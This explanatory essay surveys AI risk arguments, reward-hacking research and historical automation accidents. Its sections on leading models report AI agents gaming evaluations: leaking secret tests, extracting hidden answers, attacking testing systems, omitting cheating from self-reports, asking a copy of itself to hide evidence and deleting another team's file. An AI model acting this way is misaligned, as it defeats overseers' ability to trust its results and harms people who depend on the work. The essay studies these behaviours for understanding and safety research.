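In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, Nicholas Agar (2016), a philosopher in New Zealand, granted that people could do little about a superintelligence that had already decided to kill them. But he thought Bostrom's scenarios supported only that conditional claim, and gave no reason to think that AI research was likely to produce such a machine.

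Agar divided unsolved technical problems into those that people can reasonably expect to solve and those that they can't. In early 2016 nobody could make a battery that would take a car 600 kilometres, but battery designers knew roughly where the answer would come from and mainly had to continue their work. Tesla passed that range in 2020. Nobody has any idea how to fetch a live Tyrannosaurus from the past, so it would be foolish to start building a cage for one. Agar put the control of AI in the same group as the battery.

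Agar was optimistic because he thought machines learn to act in the world only gradually. Watson, the IBM computer that beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city but could not plan a trip there. Agar expected the first machines with goals of their own to be similarly clumsy. If a machine built to study cancer developed the goal of giving people cancer, it would probably reveal this goal by advising them to smoke and use sunbeds. Programmers would then correct it much as parents correct a child, except that they could rewrite the code responsible.

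Much of this has held up. Developers release a series of imperfect systems, find bad behaviour in them and train it away. Agar also expected many machines of differing ability to keep one another in check, and several companies now have leading models of comparable strength.

Agar's remark about code has not held up, since a trained neural network has no offending line. Cegłowski, who was on Agar's side of the wider debate, had noticed that the trained systems of 2016 were fairly opaque and that the main way to change them was to train them on more data. Retraining can remove the behaviour that people have seen but leave the tendency that produced it. Agar's assumption that bad goals will be obvious early is a larger problem. A clumsy machine reveals its goals because it does not understand how people will react, but machines get better at understanding this as they become more capable. Gradual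 progress helps only if people keep finding faults faster than machines get better at hiding them.

Agar did not claim that the risk was zero. He compared AI research to a morning jog, which briefly raises the chance of a fatal heart attack but is worth it for most people. The comparison fits less well when a few companies decide how much risk to take for everyone else, because joggers choose the risk for themselves.

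### Multiplying the premises

Michael Shermer, the editor of *Skeptic* magazine, objected in 2017 that the case for catastrophe depends on a series of separate claims and fails if any of them is false. The point is sound, and a long story can feel more convincing than a short one even though each added step makes it less probable.

Suppose someone gives each of the five premises a probability of 0.8, and suppose they are independent, so that learning that one is true would not change the probability of the others. The probability that all five are true is

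0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

A person can therefore think that every step is quite likely but that the conclusion is unlikely. Even so, a one-in-three chance of extinction would be an extraordinary risk.

The premises are not independent, though. If machines turn out to be excellent at AI research, that makes it more likely that they can far surpass people, that the gap will open quickly and that nobody will be able to correct an error in time. Suppose there is a 75 percent chance that AI is this sort of technology, in which case each premise has a probability of 0.95, and a 25 percent chance that it is not, in which case each has a probability of 0.35. Each premise still has an overall probability of 0.8. But the probability that all five are true is now

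0.75 × 0.95⁵ + 0.25 × 0.35⁵ ≈ 0.58

With other kinds of dependence, five premises at 0.8 could have a joint probability anywhere from 0 to 0.8.

The result also depends on how many steps the argument is divided into. Multiplying ten steps with a probability of 0.8 each gives 0.11, and a critic can always find more steps. Graves replied to Shermer that many steps have alternatives. Advanced AI might come from better algorithms, faster hardware or copying the brain. If each route had an independent 40 percent chance of working, the chance of at least one working would be 1 − 0.6³, or about 0.78.

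The same applies to the argument as a whole. Even if machines improved slowly, people might lose control of them by coming to depend on them too heavily to switch them off, so catastrophe might not require the premise about speed. The product is therefore at most the probability of one route to catastrophe. Since nobody measured the 0.8, the calculation is useful mainly for finding which premise two people disagree about.

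### Two opposed accounts from 2025

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI hold nearly all the premises with great confidence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) they argue that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, adjusting billions of numbers until the output scores well, so nobody can choose what the resulting system will want. They mainly compare this to evolution, which selected people who liked energy-rich food but produced people who make sweeteners that contain no energy. They expect a superintelligence to have wants just as distant from its training, to have no use for people and to win any conflict with them. They also argue that engineers can practise only on machines too weak to kill everyone, so the first real test of their methods will be the first machine strong enough to do so. They call for an international halt to developing more advanced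 AI.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premises about speed and irreversibility. They argue that building products takes longer than improving AI methods, and that getting people and institutions to use those products takes longer still, as it did with electricity, which took decades. They also distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning what people allow it to affect. They argue that a company will not put a machine in charge of anything important until the machine has proved reliable in less important work, and that one that took its instructions as literally as the paperclip maximiser would fail long before then. They recommend making society more resilient and warn that drastic attempts to prevent superintelligence could concentrate power and make things worse.

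Developments since then have only partly supported Narayanan and Kapoor. Institutions change slowly, and an agent that fails at more than half of freelance projects will not replace most office workers soon. But AI laboratories have adopted AI very quickly, and quick adoption in that industry matters most for an intelligence explosion, which could happen before hospitals and law firms catch up.

The two accounts also disagree about how strongly a system's good record suggests that it is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the problems with a dangerous system to show up in minor jobs before anyone gives it a major one. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sufficiently capable system to do minor jobs well whatever its goals, because doing them badly would keep it from getting the major one.

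## How learning systems went wrong in experiments

The paperclip maker and the chess robot are imaginary, but in June 2016 six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley looked for milder versions of the same failures in learning systems that engineers could already build. Their paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, sets aside extreme scenarios about superintelligence and sorts accidents by where in the design process something went wrong.

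### Five accidents and a cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues traced accidents to three origins:

- The designers give the system the wrong objective.
- The designers know the right objective, or could at least judge results by it, but checking is too expensive to do often.
- The objective is right, but the system learns badly because it has too little experience or the wrong kind.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) describes five problems that could all affect an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Two come from wrong objectives, two from bad learning, and one from objectives that are too hard to evaluate often.

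| Origin | Problem | What the cleaning robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because it can then clean faster |
| Wrong objective | Reward hacking | Switch off its own vision so that it sees no mess |
| Objective too costly to check often | Scalable oversight | Throw away a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers |
| Faulty learning | Unsafe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical outlet |
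| Faulty learning | Changed conditions, or "distributional shift" | Use harsh chemicals in the office because they worked on a factory floor |

The vase is one of Russell's omitted variables. A designer could subtract points for breaking it, but the robot could also short out sockets or damage walls, and nobody can list every possible kind of damage. Amodei and colleagues hoped that machines could learn to avoid damage in general. Painting and cleaning robots have different jobs, but neither should knock over furniture, so training on one job might help with the other.

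A robot that breaks a vase while cleaning an office still gets the office clean, but with reward hacking, the job itself may not get done. For example, a robot that earns points for seeing no mess can close its eyes instead of cleaning.

The oversight problem arises because judging a robot's work properly takes time. The office manager might really want work that they would be happy with after inspecting it for a few hours. Nobody can do that for thousands of training attempts, so the designers use a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot that pushes dirt under the rug then does well. One of the remedies in the paper is to give the robot the full assessment on a small share of attempts, perhaps 10 percent, and let it learn which quick checks predict that assessment. Occasionally looking under the rug would then discourage the robot from hiding dirt there.

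Unsafe exploration is a hazard of learning by trial and error, since the learner has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict. The worst result in a video game is a lost game, but a robot helicopter can crash. Engineers at the time handled this with fixed rules, such as making the helicopter climb whenever it came too close to the ground. Such rules work when the dangers are few and the designers know them all. Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could list all the dangers for a system that runs a power grid.

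When conditions change, a system may perform badly and give no sign of it. Speech-recognition programs trained on clean recordings made many mistakes on noisy ones, yet often reported high confidence in their answers. The cleaning robot, seeing an office pet for the first time, might try to wash it with soap. Amodei and colleagues therefore wanted systems to detect unfamiliar conditions, so that they could act cautiously or ask a person.

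Exploration and changed conditions can cause problems even when the objective is well chosen. If someone wrote down human values perfectly, they would still have to stop a robot from mopping an electrical outlet while it learned what those values required.

### Why penalising change goes wrong

An obvious remedy for side effects is to deduct points for "change to the environment". The simplest penalty depends on how much the office differs from its state when the robot started. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a robot with this penalty would resist every source of change, including nature and people.

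Suppose the robot loses one point for each object that is no longer in its original state. If a worker eats a sandwich that was on the desk, the robot loses a point although it did nothing. It therefore has a reason to keep the worker away from the sandwich, and to stop a plant from growing.

A better penalty compares the office with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. The worker would have eaten the sandwich anyway, so the robot gets no penalty for the meal.

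| Penalty compares the office with | Worker eats the sandwich | Robot prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| The office at the start | −1 | 0 |
| The office with an idle robot | 0 | −1 |

This version also has problems, because standing still can be harmful, for instance when the robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box. The designers also have to decide how to measure change. A spinning fan could count as changing because its blades move, or as unchanging because it keeps spinning, and the penalty depends on which description they choose.

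Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising influence, so that the robot would not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it had no use for the water there. Researchers already had a measure called *empowerment*, but it measures how precisely an agent's actions control its surroundings, not how important the effects are. A button that cuts the power to a million homes counts for only one bit of empowerment because it has two settings, while a bystander who writes down everything the robot does gives it the maximum. Penalising influence might even lead the robot to smash the vase at once, to remove the option of breaking it later.

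### Where reward hacks come from

Amodei and colleagues argued that reward hacks have general causes, so careful designers will encounter them as well as careless ones.

One cause is that a machine rarely observes its goal directly. A cleaning robot sees the office only through its camera, so its reward depends on what the camera shows. Another cause is Goodhart's law. A cleaner who does more work normally uses more bleach, but a robot that earns points for using bleach can pour it down the drain. Feedback loops can have a similar effect. If a website shows popular advertisements in larger type, people click on them more, and an advertisement that was briefly popular can become permanently dominant.

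Learning systems can also exploit hardware. Researchers once used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies designs and keeps the best, to create a circuit that would keep time. The algorithm instead produced a radio that picked up the regular signals of a nearby computer. In the extreme case, called *wireheading*, a machine tampers with whatever calculates its reward. Every reward is computed somewhere, on a chip or in a person's head, and a machine that can reach that place may be able to raise its score directly. If a person hands out the reward, the machine has an incentive to coerce that person.

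The paper lists about ten partial remedies. Designers can cap the reward, which removes the incentive for extreme and unlikely schemes but does not stop the robot from closing its eyes. They can combine several rewards, although the same trick may exploit them all. They can also set *trip wires*, loopholes that they deliberately leave open and monitor to detect cheating. Amodei and colleagues warned that a sufficiently capable system might recognise a trip wire, avoid it and do harm less obviously.

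### The boat race

The CoastRunners experiment followed six months later. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. The boat that circled in the lagoon scored higher than human players and higher than any boat could by completing the course in the normal way.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a boat that follows the course collects 100 points on the way and finishes after 60 seconds. In the lagoon, three targets worth 10 points each return every 10 seconds, so in the same minute a circling boat collects

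3 × 10 × 6 = 180 points

The training counts only points, so it gives no reward for crossing the finishing line itself. A bonus for finishing would help only if it exceeded 80 points over one minute. If the boat could circle for ten minutes, the loop would earn 1,800 points and the bonus would have to exceed 1,700.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from DeepMind, describes the points for targets as a *shaping reward*, which designers give along the way to make a task easier to learn. Such rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based", which offers a neater repair. In its simplest form, the designer gives every position a value and awards the boat points only for changes in value. If the value is the distance covered along the course, moving ten metres forward earns 10 points and moving ten metres back loses 10. A full circle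 earns nothing because it ends where it began.

The problem is easy to fix once someone has seen the loop. But OpenAI's researchers were specialists whose program worked as built, and they did not predict what it would do. This is good evidence that competent people can choose an objective that rewards something they do not want.

The boat program was narrow and had no concept of its designers' wishes, so it could not have respected or ignored them. Its behavior is therefore not evidence about machines that do understand what their designers want, and it cannot settle the dispute between Loosemore and his critics over whether an intelligent machine would notice that its goal was a mistake. The program also had no model of an off switch, and the people watching saw the trouble at once and lost nothing.

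By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 cases in which a system met its stated objective without doing what its designers intended. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it. In another, a simulated robot that was supposed to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, exploiting a fault in the simulator. The failure takes many forms, but the collection can't be used to estimate how common it is, because nobody counted the projects in which the objective worked.

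Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that the same kind of search that flips a block also found AlphaGo's move 37, which astonished Go experts and helped it win the second game against Lee Sedol. A weak algorithm may miss the loophole in a slightly wrong objective and do roughly what people wanted, but a strong one finds it. Designers would therefore have to get better at specifying tasks as fast as their systems got better at exploiting mistakes.

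### From scores to human judgement

OpenAI proposed several remedies for cases like the boat. A program could learn from demonstrations, and since most people who play the game try to finish the race, a program that imitated them would too. People could also judge the program's behaviour as it trained, and OpenAI thought a very small amount of this feedback might have stopped the circling. Another idea was to train on many games and infer a common-sense objective from them. But OpenAI warned that a program trained on many racing games with little penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving the road as unimportant where the stakes were higher.

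Demonstrations and human feedback are now standard in training language models. They removed much of the need to write an objective by hand, but made people's ratings the objective.

Krakovna and colleagues describe an early experiment in which a person watched through a camera and judged a simulated robot hand's attempts to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be holding it. More feedback can correct such a trick once somebody notices it, but tricks are much harder to notice in ten thousand lines of software than with a ball on a table.

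For tasks like programming, developers have therefore added automatic checks. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a model works on a problem from a real software project and is rewarded if its code passes a set of tests. Tests are inexpensive to run, and flattery has no effect on them. But passing them is only a proxy for solving the problem, and a model that can read files and run commands has many ways to pass the tests without solving it.

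### Reward hacking in leading models

Researchers can study the problem by leaving loopholes on purpose. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) trained language models in four games, each with a different weakness, such as a misleading measure of success, a reward that the model could tamper with, or a rule that let the model evaluate itself. The models often learned to exploit the weakness without being told to. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted a set of small grid puzzles, designed to expose safety problems in reinforcement learning, into text. Both leading and mid-sized language models gamed the puzzles.

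*EvilGenie* (2025) tested three commercial coding agents on 145 clearly worded programming problems and 9 ambiguous ones. All three agents hacked some of the clear problems, and hacking was far more common on the ambiguous ones. Nine problems are too few for a reliable rate, but the difference makes sense because an honest solution to an ambiguous problem may fail the tests through no fault of the programmer.

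Cheating can also ruin the measurement of what a model can do. METR rates models by their *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds half the time. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that would reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these cases:

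| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, looked for cheating in its cybersecurity exercises. The model has to find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated computer network. It may break into the target, but the rules put some methods and systems off limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) counts it as cheating when a model leaves the permitted scope or does something the rules forbid. AISI used another language model to look for such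 actions in the records, and warned that it probably missed some. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* lists the rates, based on 475 runs for each model:

| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

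Some models searched the internet for the solution. Others attacked the computer they were running on, or probed the testing software for the answer. AISI had made a mistake in setting up one exercise, so it could not be solved without cheating. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, and set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI thought it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

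Unlike the boat program, these models had access to the rules and could interpret ordinary English. AISI asked them afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious. They did not reliably mention the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, but in some runs a model's written reasoning raised the question of whether a step would be cheating, and the model then took the step.

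In a November 2026 experiment, Gui gave models difficult programming problems in an environment where the answer could not leak, and recorded whether they looked for it anyway. Nearly every model did. Some searched the project's history for the official fix. Some went further and inspected the database where the version-control system stores its files, or searched the whole computer for a newer copy of the program or the hidden tests. The models differed in how often they tried and how far they went, and they made most of their attempts on the hardest problems.

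### A shortcut or a strategy?

Gui considers this behaviour a "learned shortcut". He thinks the models learned to look for the answer because it was available in their training environments. If he is right, developers can do a lot to prevent this by making answers inaccessible during training.

The other possibility is that models learn the more general behaviour of producing whatever is rewarded by their *grader*, the program, model or person that scores the output. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, gives a small example. A model was asked for a random odd number and also given a stray block of data about a grader rewarding even ones. It reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

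Written reasoning is an unreliable guide, because a model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the belief and watched what happened to the behaviour:

1. They made two copies of the same model.
2. They trained one copy on invented articles and textbooks according to which graders reward a particular style of code, while OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style. The styles were two ways of writing a loop in the programming language Python.
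3. They trained the other copy on similar documents with the preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each used the style.

The result is the *grader gap*:

grader gap = rate of the style when the grader likes it − rate of the style when the grader dislikes it

If one copy uses the style in 80 percent of its programs and the other in 30 percent, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that sided with OpenAI's leadership would have a negative gap. Reading about a style might in itself lead a model to use it more, but both copies read about both styles, so comparing them largely cancels out that effect.

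Højmark and colleagues applied the method to several saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run focused on capability, with no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from the early versions to the late ones. When the documents set other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed near zero. Training had made the model more responsive to graders specifically rather than to authority in general.

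They then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to complete the task. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it had learned that graders reward honesty or that they reward completing the task by any means. This affected the early version much less.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues used a version of gpt-oss-120b that another group had deliberately trained to hack its rewards. Its average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. Kimi K2.5, which had similar training, changed far less, matching the other group's impression that it had learned reward hacking less strongly.

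The o3 versions were never released to the public, so these results show what reinforcement learning can produce before developers try to correct it. They do suggest that Gui's explanation is incomplete. Both explanations may hold, since a model can skip a difficult test out of narrow habit without reasoning about a grader, and a model that tries to satisfy its grader can behave well as long as the grader rewards good work. The difference matters for the remedy, because closing a leak removes a shortcut but may teach a model that tries to satisfy its grader only that this particular trick no longer earns a reward.

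The boat program had no representation of its designers, or of the scoring system as something separate from the game. More recent language models can represent what the user wants, what the developer wants and what the grader rewards, but training can still favour what the grader rewards. Loosemore's critics relied on this distinction between understanding and motivation, and researchers can now measure it.

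### Rarer or subtler?

Reward hacking has become rarer in some of the newest models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record launched in December 2026 by the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, reports how often 20 models cheated in 25 ordinary work scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent.

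*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the worst result was 62.8 percent, for Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs and its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, in 4.1 percent, with an uncertainty range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for the lower figure. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. Under the 2016 classification, that is closer to a harmful side effect than to reward hacking, so Gray Swan's rates cover more than reward hacking in the narrow sense.

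Developers also report improvement. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that, in a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many warnings for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

It is less clear that greater capability reduces hacking. *EvilGenie* found that among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones hacked less. AISI found no clear trend in either direction and concluded that the details of training matter a great deal. The three OpenAI models in its test differed by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance.

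A falling cheating rate on a fixed set of tasks can also mislead. Suppose two models never cheat on tasks they can solve honestly and cheat on 30 percent of the others. The weaker model cannot solve 40 tasks out of 100, so it cheats on 12. The stronger model cannot solve 10, so it cheats on 3. Its rate is a quarter as high, although both models cheat equally often on tasks they cannot solve. On a harder set with 40 tasks beyond its ability, the stronger model would also cheat on 12. Gui's results fit this pattern, since the models in his experiment mostly went looking for answers on the hardest problems.

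One way round this is to set a task that no model can solve within the rules, as AISI did by mistake. Anthropic added such a task to its pre-release tests in 2026, after cybersecurity incidents revealed severe misbehaviour that it had not predicted from its earlier checks. It also wrote that reducing reward hacking in training was becoming harder.

Researchers cannot easily tell whether cheating has become subtler, because successful concealment leaves no record. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly. OpenAI had detected and reported the behaviour, and METR thought the company would probably also have detected something worse. METR partly credited OpenAI's policy of not training the model on its written reasoning, since penalising bad reasoning would push the model to hide it. But in some of the incidents OpenAI reported, the model had tried to get another copy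 of itself to conceal evidence. METR wrote that it might become more worried if later models showed far less bad behaviour, because they could have learned to evade detection.

Both frequent and infrequent cheating count as bad news under this argument, so it may seem that no evidence could count against it. METR answers that outsiders need deep access to a developer's internal systems to check whether training has removed the behaviour or only the signs of it. The grader gap offers another check. If GPT-6.2 Astra cheats in only 0.8 percent of runs because it has no tendency to cheat, that figure should stay low when researchers train a copy to believe that graders reward cheating.

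## Accidents outside the laboratory

In the mid-2010s, few learning machines had caused serious accidents, so people arguing about AI risk borrowed examples from older technology: a rocket, a radiotherapy clinic, a power grid and a stock market. In 2016 they could add a chatbot, a car and a program that scores criminal defendants. Unlike the boat race, several of these failures killed people or cost a great deal of money. The examples, often cited together as proof that machines do things nobody wants, include bugs, systems used outside the conditions they were built for, and competent pursuit of a wrong objective. A more capable program would have fewer bugs and cope with more conditions, but it would also be better at pursuing a wrong objective, as the vacuum cleaner does when it dumps dirt to collect it again.

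### Three software disasters

Omohundro listed three disasters in 2013 to show that the usual ways of writing software were not reliable enough for autonomous machines. One was the explosion of an Ariane 5 rocket. Jacques-Louis Lions, who chaired the official inquiry, traced it to a function that the rocket did not need (*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, 1996).

The function aligned the rocket's guidance unit before launch and had no use after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that engineers could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch procedure, but its engineers preferred not to change software that had worked well. The new rocket gained horizontal speed much faster, and about 37 seconds into the flight the function produced the number that was too large for its 16-bit format.

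The rocket could have survived that error. The specification required the guidance unit to shut down after any error, because its designers had planned for random hardware faults and supplied a backup. But the backup ran the same software and had already shut down for the same reason. The main computer then read the failed unit's error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. The rocket veered so sharply that its boosters tore away, which triggered its self-destruct system.

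The engineers had looked for this kind of error and identified seven variables that could cause it. They protected four but left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that those values could never get too large. They had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. Lions concluded that a simulated flight on the ground would have exposed the fault.

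The Panama overdoses began when staff at the National Oncology Institute worked around a limit in their planning software. The software calculated how long to expose each cancer patient to radiation. Staff placed shielding blocks in the beam to protect healthy tissue, but the software accepted at most four. In August 2000 a doctor wanted five, and staff found that they could enter several blocks as if they were one.

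The International Atomic Energy Agency sent a team to investigate. According to its report, *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001), at least one way of entering the combined block made the software give about twice the correct treatment time. The program showed no warning, and its diagram looked the same as a correct one. Nobody checked the new method by hand or with a test measurement, and the institute treated 28 patients this way before it discovered the problem in March 2001.

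Eight of the patients had died by the time the team arrived. The team thought that radiation had probably caused at least five of the deaths and that cancer had probably caused one. It lacked the information to decide about the other two. Omohundro blames the error for at least eight deaths, more than the team had established. The toll may have reached eight later, because the team expected about three quarters of the 20 survivors to develop serious complications, some of them possibly fatal.

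Omohundro's remaining example is the blackout of 14 August 2003, which affected an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Canada, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2003). Omohundro says the cause was a *race condition* in the software that warned operators of trouble. A race condition is a fault that appears only when two operations happen with unlucky timing.

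The task force's final report, *August 14th Blackout*, gives a longer account. The alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, stalled soon after 2:14 p.m. The company had no alert for a failure of this software, so its operators took the silence to mean all was well. When the main server failed, the stalled program moved to the backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server but did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working.

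Between 3:05 and 3:41, three major power lines touched overgrown trees and shut down. None was overloaded, and one was carrying only 44 percent of its rated load. Neighbouring companies telephoned to report problems, but FirstEnergy's operators saw nothing wrong on their own screens and did not recognise the emergency.

The task force found four groups of causes: FirstEnergy did not understand the weaknesses of its network, notice that the network was deteriorating or trim its trees, and the regional organisations that oversaw the grid gave the company too little help. In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), NERC, the industry's reliability council, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and holds people and organisations responsible. Omohundro was right that the alarm software had a serious bug, but wrong to call it the cause of the blackout.

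### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported. Prices recovered most of the loss within about twenty minutes.

Two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated the flash crash. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) gives an edited summary of their findings. A large investment fund set out to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The value of these contracts follows an index of 500 large companies. The fund set its selling program to target 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or speed.

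This rule works if heavy trading means many people want to buy. But that afternoon, high-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

In an invented example, if investors trade 10,000 contracts in a minute, the selling program's target for the next minute is 900. If fast traders then exchange another 30,000 among themselves, the target rises to 3,600, although nobody new wants to buy. The fund had once made a similar sale using some human traders and several programs that took account of price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours then, but only 20 minutes on 6 May.

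An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and their price then began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling. Some sold for a penny and others for $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

OODA Loop's *Artificial Intelligence Isn't a Threat Yet* (2015) uses flash crashes to show that a machine "doesn't have to be superintelligent to do a lot of damage". That is true, but the article blames minor bugs, whereas the regulators described a selling program that followed the fund's instructions. The crash is therefore better evidence for the argument about omitted values. The objective left out the price, just as the harvest target left out the river, and trading volume was a poor proxy for the number of willing buyers. But the program followed a fixed rule and did not search for better ways to sell, so the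 crash provides little evidence about what a strong optimiser would do.

Deliberate manipulation also contributed. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), Sarao, a British trader, admitted that, to push prices down, he flooded the market with large sell orders he meant to cancel. On the day of the crash, these orders made up 20 to 29 percent of all offers to sell E-Mini contracts. He cancelled them about a minute before the steepest fall began.

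Bostrom retold the crash in *Superintelligence*. Steve Grossi, who reviewed the book on his blog in May 2016, concluded that an instruction can be sensible 99.9 percent of the time and catastrophic when its assumptions fail. Bates reports that participants at the Harvard workshop that February thought the financial system could be used to predict problems in other sectors because it changes so quickly. They heard about a librarian who had lost half of her retirement savings in three minutes.

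### A chatbot, a car and a risk score

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for young Americans, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. It was supposed to learn from its conversations and become more entertaining. Within a day it was posting racist messages and praise for Hitler, and Microsoft withdrew it.

Peter Lee, a Microsoft research executive, apologised two days later in *Learning from Tay's introduction*. He wrote that a group of users had mounted a coordinated attack on a weakness in the program, and that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one. The company already ran a similar chatbot in China, XiaoIce, with about 40 million users, and Lee said its success had led the company to wonder how such a program would do in a very different culture. Tay's failure therefore combined new conditions with deliberate misuse, and nothing in Lee's account suggests that Tay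 was competently maximising anything.

On 7 May 2016 Joshua Brown died in Florida when his Tesla drove under the trailer of a lorry that was turning across the road. He was using Autopilot, a system that kept the car in its lane and at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Tesla said that neither Brown nor Autopilot had detected the trailer's white side against a bright sky.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2017 that Tesla had not designed Autopilot to detect vehicles crossing the car's path. The company advised drivers to use it on motorways, where vehicles don't cross, but drivers could also use it on other roads. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of Brown's journey, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The board blamed the lorry driver for failing to give way and Brown for relying too much on the automation. It also found that Tesla's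 design had contributed to the crash by allowing this overreliance.

American courts used COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe, to estimate how likely defendants were to commit another crime. The two sides in the dispute about these risk scores disagreed about what the program should achieve. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation by Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson and colleagues. They compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county with what they did over the next two years.

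| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Labelled lower risk, among those who did reoffend | 28.0% | 47.7% |

ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against black people. Northpointe replied in July that ProPublica had used the wrong measure. A judge who sees a label needs to know how often it is correct, and the program's labels were correct about equally often for the two groups. In ProPublica's data, 63 percent of the black defendants and 59 percent of the white defendants labelled higher risk later reoffended.

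Both sets of figures can be right. Suppose that 50 of the 100 people in group A will reoffend, and 30 of the 100 in group B. A program labels 50 people in A and 30 in B as high risk, and 60 percent of its labels are correct in each group. It has then wrongly labeled 20 of the 50 people in group A who will not reoffend, or 40 percent, compared with 12 of 70 in group B, or 17 percent. Later in 2016, Jon Kleinberg and two colleagues proved that no score can satisfy both kinds of standard when the groups reoffend at different rates, except in special cases such as perfect prediction.

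To settle this disagreement, people have to decide which kind of fairness matters more, and a programmer can't do that by fixing a bug. Both measures also rely on police records. If the police are more likely to arrest black people for the same behaviour, the records overstate how often black people reoffend. The case is good evidence that one number can leave out something people value, but COMPAS only made predictions, and judges decided what to do with them.

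### What the old cases can show

| Event | Main kind of failure | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | Bug and changed conditions | Experts can misjudge a risk they have examined |
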